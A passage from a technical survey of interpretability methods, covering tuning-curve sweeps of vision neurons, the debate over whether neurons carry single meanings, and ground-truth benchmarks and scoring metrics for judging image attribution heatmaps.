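The response varied unevenly across the grids, and changes in orientation or curvature that a person could barely see moved it by several standard deviations. The researchers concluded that curve detectors are fragile, and they saw the same problem in other families of neurons, as early as the network's second layer. The score from a coarse grid therefore depends partly on whether its points land on peaks or just beside them. Averaging over several slightly different drawings at each grid point would make the score more reliable but hide the fragility.

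The tuning curves for layer 3b also showed two large gaps in orientation that no ordinary curve neuron covered well. Neurons that respond to curves at two orientations partly fill them. The sweep could reveal that curve detectors were missing, but it couldn't find them. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, later applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found additional curve detectors that fill previous gaps.

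The tuning curve of 4a:406, a neuron in the next layer, was more misleading. It looked like that of a detector for upward-facing curves, except for puzzling responses at two other angles. Photographs showed that the neuron was responding to the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle, and the researchers decided that a tilted circle in three dimensions was a better description. Testing with more drawings of flat curves would have measured the odd responses more precisely but would not have explained them.

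The researchers say they grasped the basics of the curve family at first glance. They expected to understand it in a week but spent months on it. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) tried to automate the search for the properties that matter. They recorded a layer's activations on a million photographs, used standard statistical methods to find the main directions of variation, and synthesised images along each direction.

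Dey and colleagues first checked their method on 28 artificial filters built to vary in frequency, angle and phase. Independent component analysis recovered all three properties, principal component analysis missed angle, and two other methods found none. A person still had to look at the images and name the property, which took about two minutes for each direction. The researchers warn of confirmation bias, because people more readily notice a property they expect. For the real network, they looked for properties that earlier work had suggested and covered only the first two layers.

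### Gratings for models of the mouse brain

*Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (Lima, Beyeler and colleagues, 2026) uses much larger sweeps and fits the tuning curves automatically. It examines "digital twins" of mouse V1, the first visual area of the cortex. A digital twin is a network trained to predict the activity of an animal's neurons, in this case from video recorded as mice moved freely. The researchers trained eight architectures three times each, then measured 108 units in every trained network.

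Their stimuli were gratings. The brightness at position (x, y) is

I(x, y) = 0.5 + (c/2) sin(2πf(x cos θ + y sin θ) + φ),

where θ is the orientation of the pattern, f is the number of stripes per pixel, φ shifts the stripes sideways and c is the contrast. The main sweep crosses 16 orientations, 16 shifts and 8 frequencies at full contrast, which makes 2,048 images. A further sweep uses eight contrasts at each unit's preferred orientation and frequency.

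Lima and colleagues average each unit's responses over the shifts and frequencies to get an orientation tuning curve. They subtract the curve's lowest value and calculate a selectivity index, which is near 0 if the remaining response is spread evenly over orientations and 1 if it occurs at only one. The index averaged about 0.3, broadly compatible with recordings from mice.

The index can be too high or too low. Subtracting the lowest point is reasonable because these units can have negative values and zero has no special meaning for them, but it gives a perfect 1 to a unit that responds with 100 at fifteen orientations and 101 at the sixteenth. Averaging over stripe positions can make the index too low. If a unit's response rises by 5 for one position of the stripes and falls by 5 for the opposite position, the changes average to zero, even if this happens at only one orientation. The same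 kind of cancellation hid the position shortcut in Sarkar's audit.

The frequency fits are also easy to pass. The fitted function has seven free parameters and the tuning curve has only eight points, so the function could follow almost any shape. A unit passes if the fit explains at least 10% of the variance. Lima and colleagues describe their thresholds as loose criteria for inclusion, which is fair, but it means that a passing fit is poor evidence that the function describes the unit.

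Two of the eight architectures predicted the responses of mouse neurons almost equally well, with correlations of 0.527 and 0.533. But a simple classifier that used their units to identify the orientation of a grating was right 78% of the time for one and 61% for the other. Networks can therefore predict neurons about equally well with different internal representations. Across all eight architectures, the selectivity of single units correlated only weakly with the classifier's accuracy (r = 0.31), so tuning curves of individual units may miss much of what a population represents.

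The full analysis took one to five hours per architecture, compared with months for ten curve neurons, partly because it left out the slow work that caught the cup rims.

The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes a sweep over target firing rates rather than an image property. The researchers used models of the visual cortex to synthesise images that should drive a monkey's neuron to 11 different firing rates, some far beyond its normal range, and then recorded the neuron. Models that had seemed equally good at predicting brain activity differed in how well they could control it. With this method, researchers don't have to guess a property such as curvature in advance, but they still have to work out what changes from one image to the next.

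### Does a neuron have one meaning?

A tuning curve is a useful explanation only if one or two factors capture most of what a neuron does. By 2023, many researchers doubted that such neurons were common. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding because many respond to mixtures of apparently unrelated things. Its vision example was an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with fewer neurons than concepts uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders to separate these concepts.

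In October 2026, Cammarata, one of the curve researchers, challenged this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the classic examples of superposition in InceptionV1 were misread. The blog post *I Can See Everything* by thezvi quotes Cammarata's account of looking again at the familiar pictures of cats and cars and realising that the neuron detects V shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that rounded shapes move its response in the opposite direction.

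The V-shape explanation is plausible, and the pointed and rounded examples tested predictions that could have failed. But there are only a handful of these pictures, and almost any two objects have some property in common. The sweep from angles to arcs suggests a stronger test. Researchers could draw V shapes with different openings, orientations and degrees of roundness, then edit images of cats and cars to remove the V and leave everything else unchanged. If the edited cat images still activated the neuron, the explanation would be incomplete.

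Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the improved network's. For Qwen3-32B, a language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron whose activation is positive for one thing and negative for another counts as two poles with one job each.

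IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks this definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of the examples still mix meanings. According to Hindustan Times, he is also concerned that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. A sweep has the same limitation, since it can confirm that a neuron has a proposed function without ruling out others.

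Most of the other recent evidence concerns language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reported that neurons are sparse, easy to describe briefly and predictable. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons contribute to the output instead of what activates them, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. A neuron could still have several meanings if they occur on different occasions.

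Even when individual neurons have clear meanings, an explanation may need too many of them to be short. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models need to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token (a word or piece of a word) rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

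Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one thing and on how far into the weak activations the researcher looks. For example, the strong activations of the curve neuron 3b:379 support the view that it has a single function, but much of its average output comes from weaker activations, where the hand labels and the explanation often disagree.

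## Where the correct answer comes from

A dataset's creator decides which property determines the label, but a model trained on it may use something else. Scimeca and colleagues' networks used colour, so anyone who had declared shape to be the correct explanation would have marked accurate explanations as wrong. A ground-truth explanation can describe either the rule in the data or the computation in the model, and an explanation of a model has to match the computation.

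*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), a toolkit for comparing explanation methods, illustrates the problem with four features. Suppose the labels depend only on A and B, but A is correlated with C, and B with D. A model can use C and D and still be very accurate. An explanation that correctly names C and D then fails the test, because the answer key lists A and B.

Agarwal and colleagues credit this objection to Faber and colleagues, who studied networks that classify graphs (sets of linked nodes). *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises their examples. A network can choose one class by default, because of constants added to its sums, without ever using the pattern that supposedly defines that class. A badly trained network may not have learned the pattern. Some answer keys are also so easy to match that picking a random node or link is enough, according to *Evaluating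 Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022).

*OpenXAI* avoids this problem by generating all the features independently, so that C cannot stand in for A. Agarwal and colleagues prove that any accurate model trained on their synthetic data will then follow the answer key. Their data are tables of numbers, however, and images are harder. If a generator makes shape independent of colour and position, a network that still names the shape accurately must be using something that depends on shape. But a shape occupies many pixels, and a network could recognise a square from its corners, its sides or the whole outline. Making the factors independent can therefore establish which factor the network uses, but not which pixels it uses, and most benchmarks are about pixels.

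Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on two images, one for each class. One showed a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left edge, and the other showed a round object in the centre and another near the lower right edge. The network classified both images correctly, and still did so when only the edge objects were present. When only the central objects were present, it got one of the two wrong. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network did not use the central objects. That is a little too strong for a test with two images, since the central objects might have contributed too weakly to change the answer. Still, an answer key that gave the central and edge objects equal credit would be wrong for this network. The experiment shows that such a mismatch can happen, but not how common it is.

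### Questions about one object

One way to narrow the gap is to use images that contain little else the model could use. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) presents a benchmark built from rendered scenes and questions about them. It has 10,000 images, each with 3 to 10 objects placed at random on a plain grey surface. The objects come in eight colours, three shapes, two sizes and two materials. The benchmark includes 39,761 simple questions, each about a single object, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" To identify the correct region, the renderer draws the scene again with the lights off and each object in a different colour.

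The network that Arras and colleagues tested answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. It could hardly have done so without using the object each question was about, because the attributes are random and the background is always the same. But high accuracy does not show that the network used nothing else. To find the tiny cyan sphere, it may have to rule out a large cyan sphere nearby. A heatmap that marks the large sphere loses points even if the network used that sphere. The ground around an object also reveals its outline, and Arras and colleagues placed objects close together partly to discourage this use of empty space.

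Arras and colleagues checked their assumption with questions about colour, since an object's colour can be read only from the object itself. Restricting the test to these questions raised the scores of the three best explanation methods by at most 0.02. They concluded that the network focuses on the target object whatever the question. This reasoning is partly circular, because the check relies on the heatmaps whose accuracy is in doubt. A more direct test, which is easy with a renderer, would be to change the other objects and see whether the network's score for its answer changes.

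The benchmark also has 100,000 complex questions, which involve comparisons, counts and spatial relations. For these, even the rule in the data doesn't determine a single region, so Arras and colleagues made three masks of increasing size for each question. For "How many objects are left from the grey cube?", the narrowest mask contains the cube and none of the objects to be counted. The argument from accuracy is also weaker here, because the network's accuracy was 93.3% on complex questions overall and as low as 72.2% on some kinds of counting.

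A safer answer key marks all objects as possibly relevant and only the background as irrelevant. Three of the ten explanation methods assigned over 90% of the importance to objects, and none of the others exceeded 73%. This test can catch gross errors, but a heatmap could pass it without showing which object mattered.

In an earlier experiment, Adebayo and colleagues paired dogs and birds with backgrounds that perfectly predicted the animal. Their network did well on the background alone, so they treated the background as the correct explanation. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a model on the same data and found that it did well on the background alone, the animal alone, or both together. High accuracy on the background alone therefore did not show that the background was the correct explanation.

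### The same images with different labels

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, compare how much an object matters to two classifiers, so they don't need to know its exact importance to either. Their dataset, BAM, consists of objects pasted into scenes, with 1,000 images for each pairing of 10 kinds of object with 10 kinds of scene. They trained one classifier to name the object and another to name the scene, using the same 100,000 images. The object should matter more to the object classifier than to the scene classifier, and they checked this by removing either the object or the scene.

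| Test images | Accuracy of object classifier | Accuracy of scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object pasted on scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy, so each classifier depends on what its labels describe. Yang and Kim then compared how much importance, on average, each heatmap method gave the object's pixels in the two classifiers. The difference was largest for Grad-CAM. The heatmaps from Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that passes back only positive values, hardly changed between classifiers and kept highlighting the object's edges.

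The *OpenXAI* objection largely doesn't apply to this approach, because the table describes the trained models and not just their data. But the table shows only which classifier relies more on the object, not how much more. Suppose one method gives the object an importance of 0.9 in the object classifier and 0.6 in the scene classifier, while another gives 0.3 and 0. Both have a difference of 0.3, although the first makes the object look important to the scene classifier, which hardly needs it. Yang and Kim treat a larger difference as better, but nobody knows what the correct difference is.

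Yang and Kim also trained ten scene classifiers, the first on images with dogs in only one kind of scene, the second with dogs in two, and so on up to all ten. Bamboo forests always had dogs. A dog should therefore become a weaker clue to bamboo as dogs appear in more kinds of scene, and be useless once they appear in all of them. Removing the dogs lowered accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 percentage points when dogs appeared in six or fewer kinds of scene, but made almost no difference when they appeared in seven or more. An answer key based on the data would have had the dog's importance decline steadily, but in these models the change was closer to a single sharp drop.

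Zhou and colleagues object that a scene classifier could always rely on the background alone. The data allow this, but the drop of 14 to 21 points shows that several of these classifiers did use the dog. Their more serious criticism is that cutting out an object leaves its outline in the surrounding pixels, so a background with a dog-shaped hole still shows that there was a dog. An object classifier might therefore use background pixels just outside the object, and a faithful heatmap that marked them would get no credit.

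### Labels set by a coin flip

Zhou and colleagues went further and made the original content of the photographs useless for predicting the labels. In their strictest setting, they took photographs of two similar bird species and replaced every label with the result of a coin flip. They then altered only the images with one of the two labels. The alteration was a watermark, a blurred edge, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colours or a stripe of noise.

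More generally, each label stays the same with probability r and flips otherwise, so a classifier that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most

max(r, 1 − r).

With a coin flip, r = 0.5 and the limit is 50%. A classifier that scores 95% on the 200 test images must be using the alteration, because the chance of scoring that high by guessing is negligible. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, and 70 of them scored above 95%.

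The correct answer for these networks is the whole region where an alteration could appear, even in images without one, because a classifier can use the absence of a watermark as evidence for the other label. None of the five explanation methods consistently gave nearly all the importance to this region. SHAP, the best of them, gave it 69% on average. A map spread evenly over the image would have given it 40%, the share of the image it covers. The methods often did better at finding a watermark than at showing that its absence mattered.

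Zhou and colleagues also examined the networks during training. As accuracy rises, a network must rely more on the alteration, so the alteration's importance in the heatmaps should rise too. Only SHAP showed this rise consistently, and only for watermarks.

Of the approaches that train an ordinary network, this one best addresses the *OpenXAI* objection, because the bird no longer predicts anything. It still doesn't justify the claim that pixels outside the altered region cannot contribute. A dark centre may come from the alteration or from a dark bird, and comparing it with the rest of the photograph helps to tell which. The surrounding pixels don't predict the label on their own, but they can help predict it when combined with the centre. A heatmap that gave them some importance could therefore be correct and still lose points. Watermarks are less of a problem, since the letters are recognisable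 by themselves.

Learning about birds also doesn't help a network predict labels set by coin flips. Zhou and colleagues tried more natural labels by raising r, but this makes the correct answer less precise. They use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit between contributors. For a nearly perfect classifier, it gives the altered region at least 1.5 − r of the credit. At r = 0.8, any share from 70% to 100% is therefore acceptable. At r = 1, which keeps the original labels, the range is 50% to 100%.

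### Mosaics

Researchers can test an existing classifier without retraining it on coin flips by joining ordinary photographs from any labelled set into a mosaic. *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* (2021) measures how much of the heatmap's importance for a class falls on the mosaic's photographs of that class. The mosaics in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) contain two photographs of the target class and two of other classes, and the paper's scores also cover negative importance, meaning evidence against a class.

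Mosaic tests assume that only the photographs of a class provide evidence for it. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) shows a mosaic with two different kinds of dog in opposite corners. The network recognised each photograph correctly on its own, but in the mosaic the second dog affected the score for the first dog's class. A heatmap that marks both dogs may therefore be faithful.

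*Focus!* uses such cases to look for biases in the model, by having a person inspect the pairs of classes with the lowest scores. But a low score alone could mean either that the explanation is wrong or that the model really uses the other photograph. A researcher who attributes a low score to bias in the model is assuming that the explanation is right, which is what the mosaic was supposed to test.

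Rao and colleagues remove the ambiguity with a setting called DiFull, in which they rebuild the network so that each photograph passes through it separately and has its own output. A photograph then cannot affect the other photographs' outputs, so any importance a heatmap gives it for those outputs must be an error. They also put the same class in two corners to catch methods that mark everything resembling the class, whether or not the network used it.

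Grad-CAM marked both copies, although only one could have influenced the output, because averaging the gradients removes the information about which copy mattered. This is an error in the rebuilt network, but it may not generalize to ordinary ones. A standard ResNet18 averages its last feature maps over all positions before a final linear layer, so the gradient is the same at every position in a given map, and averaging it loses no information.

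Plain gradients pass the test almost automatically because they are zero wherever the network has no connection. But on ordinary mosaics, they were so noisy at the pixel level that they marked the wrong photographs nearly as often as the right one. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), an extended version of the study, acknowledges that full separation does not occur in typical networks. Both versions add DiPart, a compromise in which each photograph has its own output but some influence can cross the borders.

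In DiFull, the *OpenXAI* objection does not apply to photographs that have no connection to an output, because the network's structure prevents them from affecting that output, whatever the network learned. The objection still applies within the connected photograph. If the network recognises a dog by the grass around it, a heatmap that highlights the dog instead still gets a full score.

### Weights set by hand

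Zhang and colleagues avoid training altogether. They build a network by choosing its weights, so they know how it reaches its answer. Its main task is to decide which of several colours covers the most pixels. The building block is

g_i(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1)),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. For whole numbers, g_i(x) is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. It follows that ReLU(g_{N−1}(x) − g_N(x)) is 1 only if x equals N. Three such detectors, for the red, green and blue values of a pixel, recognise one exact colour, and later layers count the matching pixels. One version has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters.

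In the answer key, every pixel in a coloured patch counts equally for or against a given answer, and the background doesn't count. An explanation method passes if its score against this key reaches 0.5, an arbitrary threshold. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often confused evidence for a colour with evidence against it. LIME failed with one program for dividing the image into regions and passed with another, even at a threshold of 0.6. Grad-CAM passed when Zhang and colleagues tested only for positive evidence and blurred the answer key to match its coarse maps.

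Integrated Gradients failed with a black reference image but passed with one in the true background colour, a very dark grey. Occlusion, which covers patches of the image and measures the change in output, showed the same pattern. Arras and colleagues had also found that Integrated Gradients was sensitive to the reference image. On simple CLEVR-XAI questions, it scored only 0.27 with a black one and did best with a grey one.

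Calling the maps with a black reference unfaithful seems too harsh. Zhang and colleagues define a pixel's relevance by what happens when it is added to or removed from the dark grey background. Sarpong and Commey's account of attribution would suggest that a map with a black reference measures something different. Knowing every weight tells the researcher how the network computes its answer, but the correct heatmap still depends on what the researcher compares the image with.

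The hand-built network can also be used to test the deletion and insertion scores. Zhang and colleagues ranked the explanation methods by each score and by agreement with the answer key. The correlation with the answer-key ranking was 0.61 for deletion and 0.42 for insertion. They then added channels that respond unpredictably to any unfamiliar colour, to imitate how a trained network behaves on off-distribution images, and the correlations fell to 0.47 and 0.02. This supports the worry about damaged images, but the researchers chose how erratic the network would be, so the size of the fall may not apply to trained networks.

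Hand-set weights fully answer the *OpenXAI* objection, because there is no training in which the network could learn something else. However, the resulting network is unlike any that people use. Its colour detectors switch off if one colour value changes by a single step out of 255, and few trained networks would be so abrupt. Zhang and colleagues describe their setup as a sanity check that can only expose bad methods. Even a failure needs careful interpretation, since a method might struggle with these artificial detectors but do better on smoother networks.

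### Sixteen benchmarks

In a review published in February 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues compared sixteen image benchmarks that supply a correct explanation. They classified each by seven features. Three describe the images: the type of element (simple shapes, complex figures or real photographs), its position and the background. The other four are how the benchmark defines the correct explanation, what form that explanation takes, whether people can apply the method to their own images, and how the benchmark scores a heatmap.

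For 12 of the 16 benchmarks, the correct explanation is a yes-or-no mask, according to the review's summary table (the text gives the number as ten but lists eleven). BAM gives only an ordering, and the other three assign values or signs. In one of these three, a network determines whether a circle is larger than a square, so the circle's pixels should count for "circle" and the square's pixels against it. A mask cannot show whether pixels count for or against an answer, and it marks a region that barely mattered the same way as one that determined the answer.

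Eleven benchmarks are tied to one dataset. The five that people can apply to their own images all arrange photographs or digits in fixed positions, usually as mosaics. This is convenient, but the most reusable benchmarks also tend to have the coarsest answers, because they cannot check anything inside a cell.

The review sorts definitions of the correct explanation into three groups. Twelve benchmarks use what it calls identity, where a model learns to detect some element and the explanation should point to that element. Three benchmarks set the importance of elements in advance. The boundary between these two groups is unclear, and the review puts BAM in one group in the text and in the other in the table. Only FunnyBirds uses interventions, removing one part of a bird at a time and measuring how the model's output changes.

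The identity group combines tests that differ in the way that matters most for the *OpenXAI* objection. The case for the mask in CLEVR-XAI rests on the network's accuracy. With Zhou and colleagues' altered photographs, the network cannot be accurate without using the alteration, and in DiFull, missing connections rule out some of the answers. A heatmap that disagrees with the mask is therefore much stronger evidence of a bad explanation in these two tests than in CLEVR-XAI.

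## Scoring heatmaps as the images get harder

Researchers need a score to compare heatmaps, even when a benchmark supplies a mask of the true region. Several scores are common, and they can give conflicting results for the same map. Let sᵢ be the absolute value of the importance that a map gives pixel i, and let R be the true region, which has k pixels.

The mass score is the share of all importance that lies inside the region:

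mass = (sum of sᵢ over R) / (sum of sᵢ over the whole image)

The rank score uses only the order of the pixels. If T is the set of the k most important pixels, then

rank = |T ∩ R| / k,

where the vertical bars count pixels. Overlap after thresholding, usually called intersection over union (IoU), first turns the map into a yes-or-no mask B by keeping only pixels above a cut-off:

IoU = |B ∩ R| / |B ∪ R|

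The cut-off often keeps exactly k pixels, and IoU then equals rank / (2 − rank). In that case, the two scores always agree on which of two maps of the same image is better, and an IoU of 0.5, the usual pass mark, means that two thirds of the top pixels lie in the region.

The earth mover's distance (EMD) also takes account of how far misplaced importance is from the region. It treats the map as a heap of earth and finds the cheapest way to move it so that it covers the region evenly, where the cost is the amount moved times the distance. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, turn this into a score where 1 is perfect:

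EMD score = 1 − (cost per unit of earth) / (longest distance between two pixels)

Here is a map of a 4 by 4 image, with the true region in bold.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | **3** | **3** | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | **1** | **1** | 0 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The region holds 8 of the 12 units of importance, so the mass score is 8/12, or 0.67. The top four pixels are the 4, both 3s and one of the 1s. Three of them lie in the region, so the rank score is 3/4 and IoU is 3/5.

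The EMD score compares the heatmap with an even covering of the region, which would put 3 units on each pixel. The 4 units in the corner therefore have to move to the two pixels that hold 1 each. Two units travel √2 and two travel √5, for a total distance of 7.3, or an average of 0.61 over all 12 units. The longest distance in the image is √18, about 4.24, so the score is 1 − 0.61/4.24 = 0.86. If the stray pixel were one column to the left, touching the region, the EMD score would rise to 0.91 and the other three scores would stay the same.

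### What a map of nothing scores

A null baseline is the score of an explanation that uses no information about the model. For heatmaps, the simplest such explanation is a uniform map, which gives every pixel the same importance.

| Score | Example map | Uniform map |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Rank (ties broken at random) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| IoU (ties broken at random) | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| EMD | 0.86 | 0.80 |

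The EMD score of 0.86 looks like the best result in the table, but it is only 0.06 above the baseline.

The scores also differ for a map that marks only part of the region, which matters because a network may recognise a square from one corner. A map with all its importance on a single pixel of the region gets a perfect mass score. Its EMD score is only 0.80, the same as the uniform map's, because the importance has to spread to the other three pixels. The uniform map would do much worse in a larger image, but Clark and colleagues acknowledge that EMD does not fully allow for models that use only part of the region, so they added the mass score.

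For the mass and rank scores, the uniform map's score is simply the share of the image that the region covers. A mass score of 0.45 is therefore excellent for an object that covers 1% of the image and nearly worthless for one that covers 40%. In a size sweep the baseline is different at every level, so researchers should report it at every level. They can also correct for it:

corrected score = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

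This gives 0 for a map no better than the baseline and 1 for a perfect one.

Any method that finds objects will beat a uniform map. An edge detector is a tougher baseline because it also finds objects, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) showed that its output can look like a heatmap. If a method scores no higher than an edge detector, its heatmaps may reflect the image rather than the network.

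### From an average to a curve

Suppose a researcher tests two methods on objects of four sizes, with the following invented mass scores.

| Object's share of image | Uniform map | Method A | Method B | A, corrected | B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.00 |

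Both methods average 0.595, but their curves of score against level are very different. Method A's raw score falls only because the baseline does, and its corrected score is almost flat. Method B is better for large objects, but its score falls steeply and reaches the baseline at the 5% level. This is both its breaking point and its worst level, and it matters far more than the average to a user who needs to find small tumours. Unlike the curve, the average also depends on how many images of each size the researcher included.

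Some sweeps test one trained network on different images. Others also change the training images and train a new network at each level. With new networks, a falling score can mean that the heatmap method got worse or that the network works differently.

### The same lesions on two backgrounds

Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021) used the smallest possible sweep, with two levels, in *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*. They trained networks to tell images with two small round lesions from images with none. One set of images had real brain MRI slices as the background, and the other had Perlin noise, a smooth random texture, cut to the shape of a brain. The lesions were identical in both sets, 10 pixels across. Each set had 60,000 images, and the networks' average accuracy was 98% on noise and 94% on MRI.

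Budding and colleagues scored eight heatmap methods on 200 images with lesions. Plain gradients did fairly well on both MRI and noise backgrounds. One version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the neurons of each layer, did well on MRI but less well on noise. PatternNet, which passes back an estimate of the signal each neuron responds to, did better on noise than on MRI. Guided Backpropagation and some other methods mostly redrew the background. The better choice between LRP and PatternNet depends on the background, which an average over the two backgrounds would hide.

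One of the study's three scores was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a random lesion pixel has more importance than a random background pixel. Its null baseline is 0.5. Nearly every method scored well on it, including methods whose maps looked poor. The two lesions cover only about 157 of the 26,880 pixels. If 1% of the background pixels (267) outranked every lesion pixel and the rest ranked below, the AUC would still be 0.99, but the rank score would be 0 because the top 157 pixels would all be background. The researchers trusted the other two scores more, which focus on the highest-ranked pixels.

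They trained three networks for each background and kept the best one, so part of the difference between backgrounds may come from the particular networks kept. Some methods also marked lesions in images that had none, mostly on MRI, and the scores could not reflect these errors because such images have no true region. *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification* (2023) avoids this problem by putting three to five lesions in every image and making the task to classify their shape as regular or irregular. The benchmarking platform *EXACT* (2024) includes images of the same design.

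### More objects and more complicated rules

*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2021) varied the reasoning the network has to learn. Its benchmark, SMERF, uses black 64-by-64-pixel images with up to three white objects in random places: a letter (A or B), a large box (10 by 10 pixels) and a small box (4 by 4). Any of them can be missing, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, or "buckets". Seven rules assign the labels.

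| Setting | Rule for the label |
|---|---|
| Simple 1 | Is the large box present? |
| Simple 2 | Is the letter A or B? |
| Complex 1 | Are both boxes present? |
| Complex 2 | With the small box present, the large box decides; otherwise the letter does |
| Complex 3 | With the large box present, the small box decides; otherwise the letter does |
| Complex 4 | With the small box present, the letter decides; otherwise the large box does |
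| Complex 5 | With the large box present, the letter decides; otherwise the small box does |

The researchers trained a network for each rule and measured its accuracy on each bucket separately. Accuracy was always at least 90% and usually close to 100%. They then used the mass score to test 15 heatmap methods, counting variants. They computed the score once for the objects that should matter and once for those that should not. A method passed if more than half of its importance fell on the objects that should matter.

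Under the simple rules, most methods passed on average, but plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and the related DeConvNet did not. One version of DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference image, passed in every bucket that contained both relevant and irrelevant objects. However, scores fell as the number of objects in the image rose, even though the network and its rule stayed the same. When other objects appeared, importance moved to them from the relevant object.

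IoU hardly changed with the number of objects, because thresholding discards the differences in importance between pixels above the threshold. Kim and colleagues give an example in which every pixel of the relevant object has importance 1 and every pixel of an irrelevant object has importance 0.8. IoU is then perfect, at 1 for the relevant object and 0 for the other. The mass scores are 0.75 and 0.24, which show that the map hardly distinguishes the two objects.

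Scores were lower under the complex rules. Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT only just passed on average, and Grad-CAM and DeepSHAP dropped further. Only one version of LRP, under one complex rule, passed in every bucket. Integrated Gradients lit up nearly every object whatever the rule, so a user could not tell from its maps which rule the network followed. The networks for complex rules were larger, which could have affected the comparison, but the researchers found the same drop when they repeated the experiments with two standard architectures.

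The worst buckets suggest that the large box, rather than complexity, explains these failures. In the setting called Complex 3 in the table, most methods passed when the small box appeared with a letter, but all failed when the large box did, with or without the small one. Thirteen of the 15 methods scored lowest on images with the large box and the letter B, where most of them gave the irrelevant letter more importance than the box.

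A map that highlighted every object equally would score much like the real methods. Suppose the letter covers 247 pixels, like the larger object in the researchers' IoU example. With only the small box present, the letter is the relevant object and would get 247/263 = 0.94 of the importance. With only the large box, that box is relevant and would get 100/347 = 0.29. With both boxes, both are relevant and would together get 116/363 = 0.32. The map would therefore pass the first case and fail the other two, as the real methods do. The study included a random map and an edge detector as null baselines, but a map of all the objects would have been more informative here.

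The answer key is also incomplete for some buckets. In Complex 3, an image with only the large box and a letter gets the label 0 because the small box is missing. The network has to detect this absence from evidence spread over the background, so a faithful map might mark some background and score lower, as with the missing watermarks in Zhou and colleagues' study.

When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, scores fell again. Even under the simple rules, every method now scored far below the pass mark in its worst bucket. They conclude that SMERF gives roughly an optimistic upper bound on how well a method will do in practice. This seems plausible for methods that fail on black backgrounds, but in the lesion study LRP did better on real MRI slices than on artificial noise, which is a reason for caution.

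### Signal strength, rules and backgrounds

Clark and colleagues built the largest of these designs. Each image is 64 pixels on a side and mixes a shape with a background:

image = α × shape + (1 − α) × background

The signal strength α runs from 0 to 1 (shape only), after both parts have been scaled to the same overall size. The shapes are tetrominoes, made of four squares each, in the form of a T or an L. Four rules connect them to the label:

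- Under the linear rule, one class has a T near the top left and the other an L near the bottom right.
- The multiplicative rule uses the same shapes in the same places, but the shape scales the background's values instead of adding to them.
- Under the XOR rule, both shapes appear in every image, each either added or subtracted, and the class depends on whether they have the same sign.
- Under the rigid rule, a T or an L appears anywhere in the image, turned by a multiple of 90 degrees.

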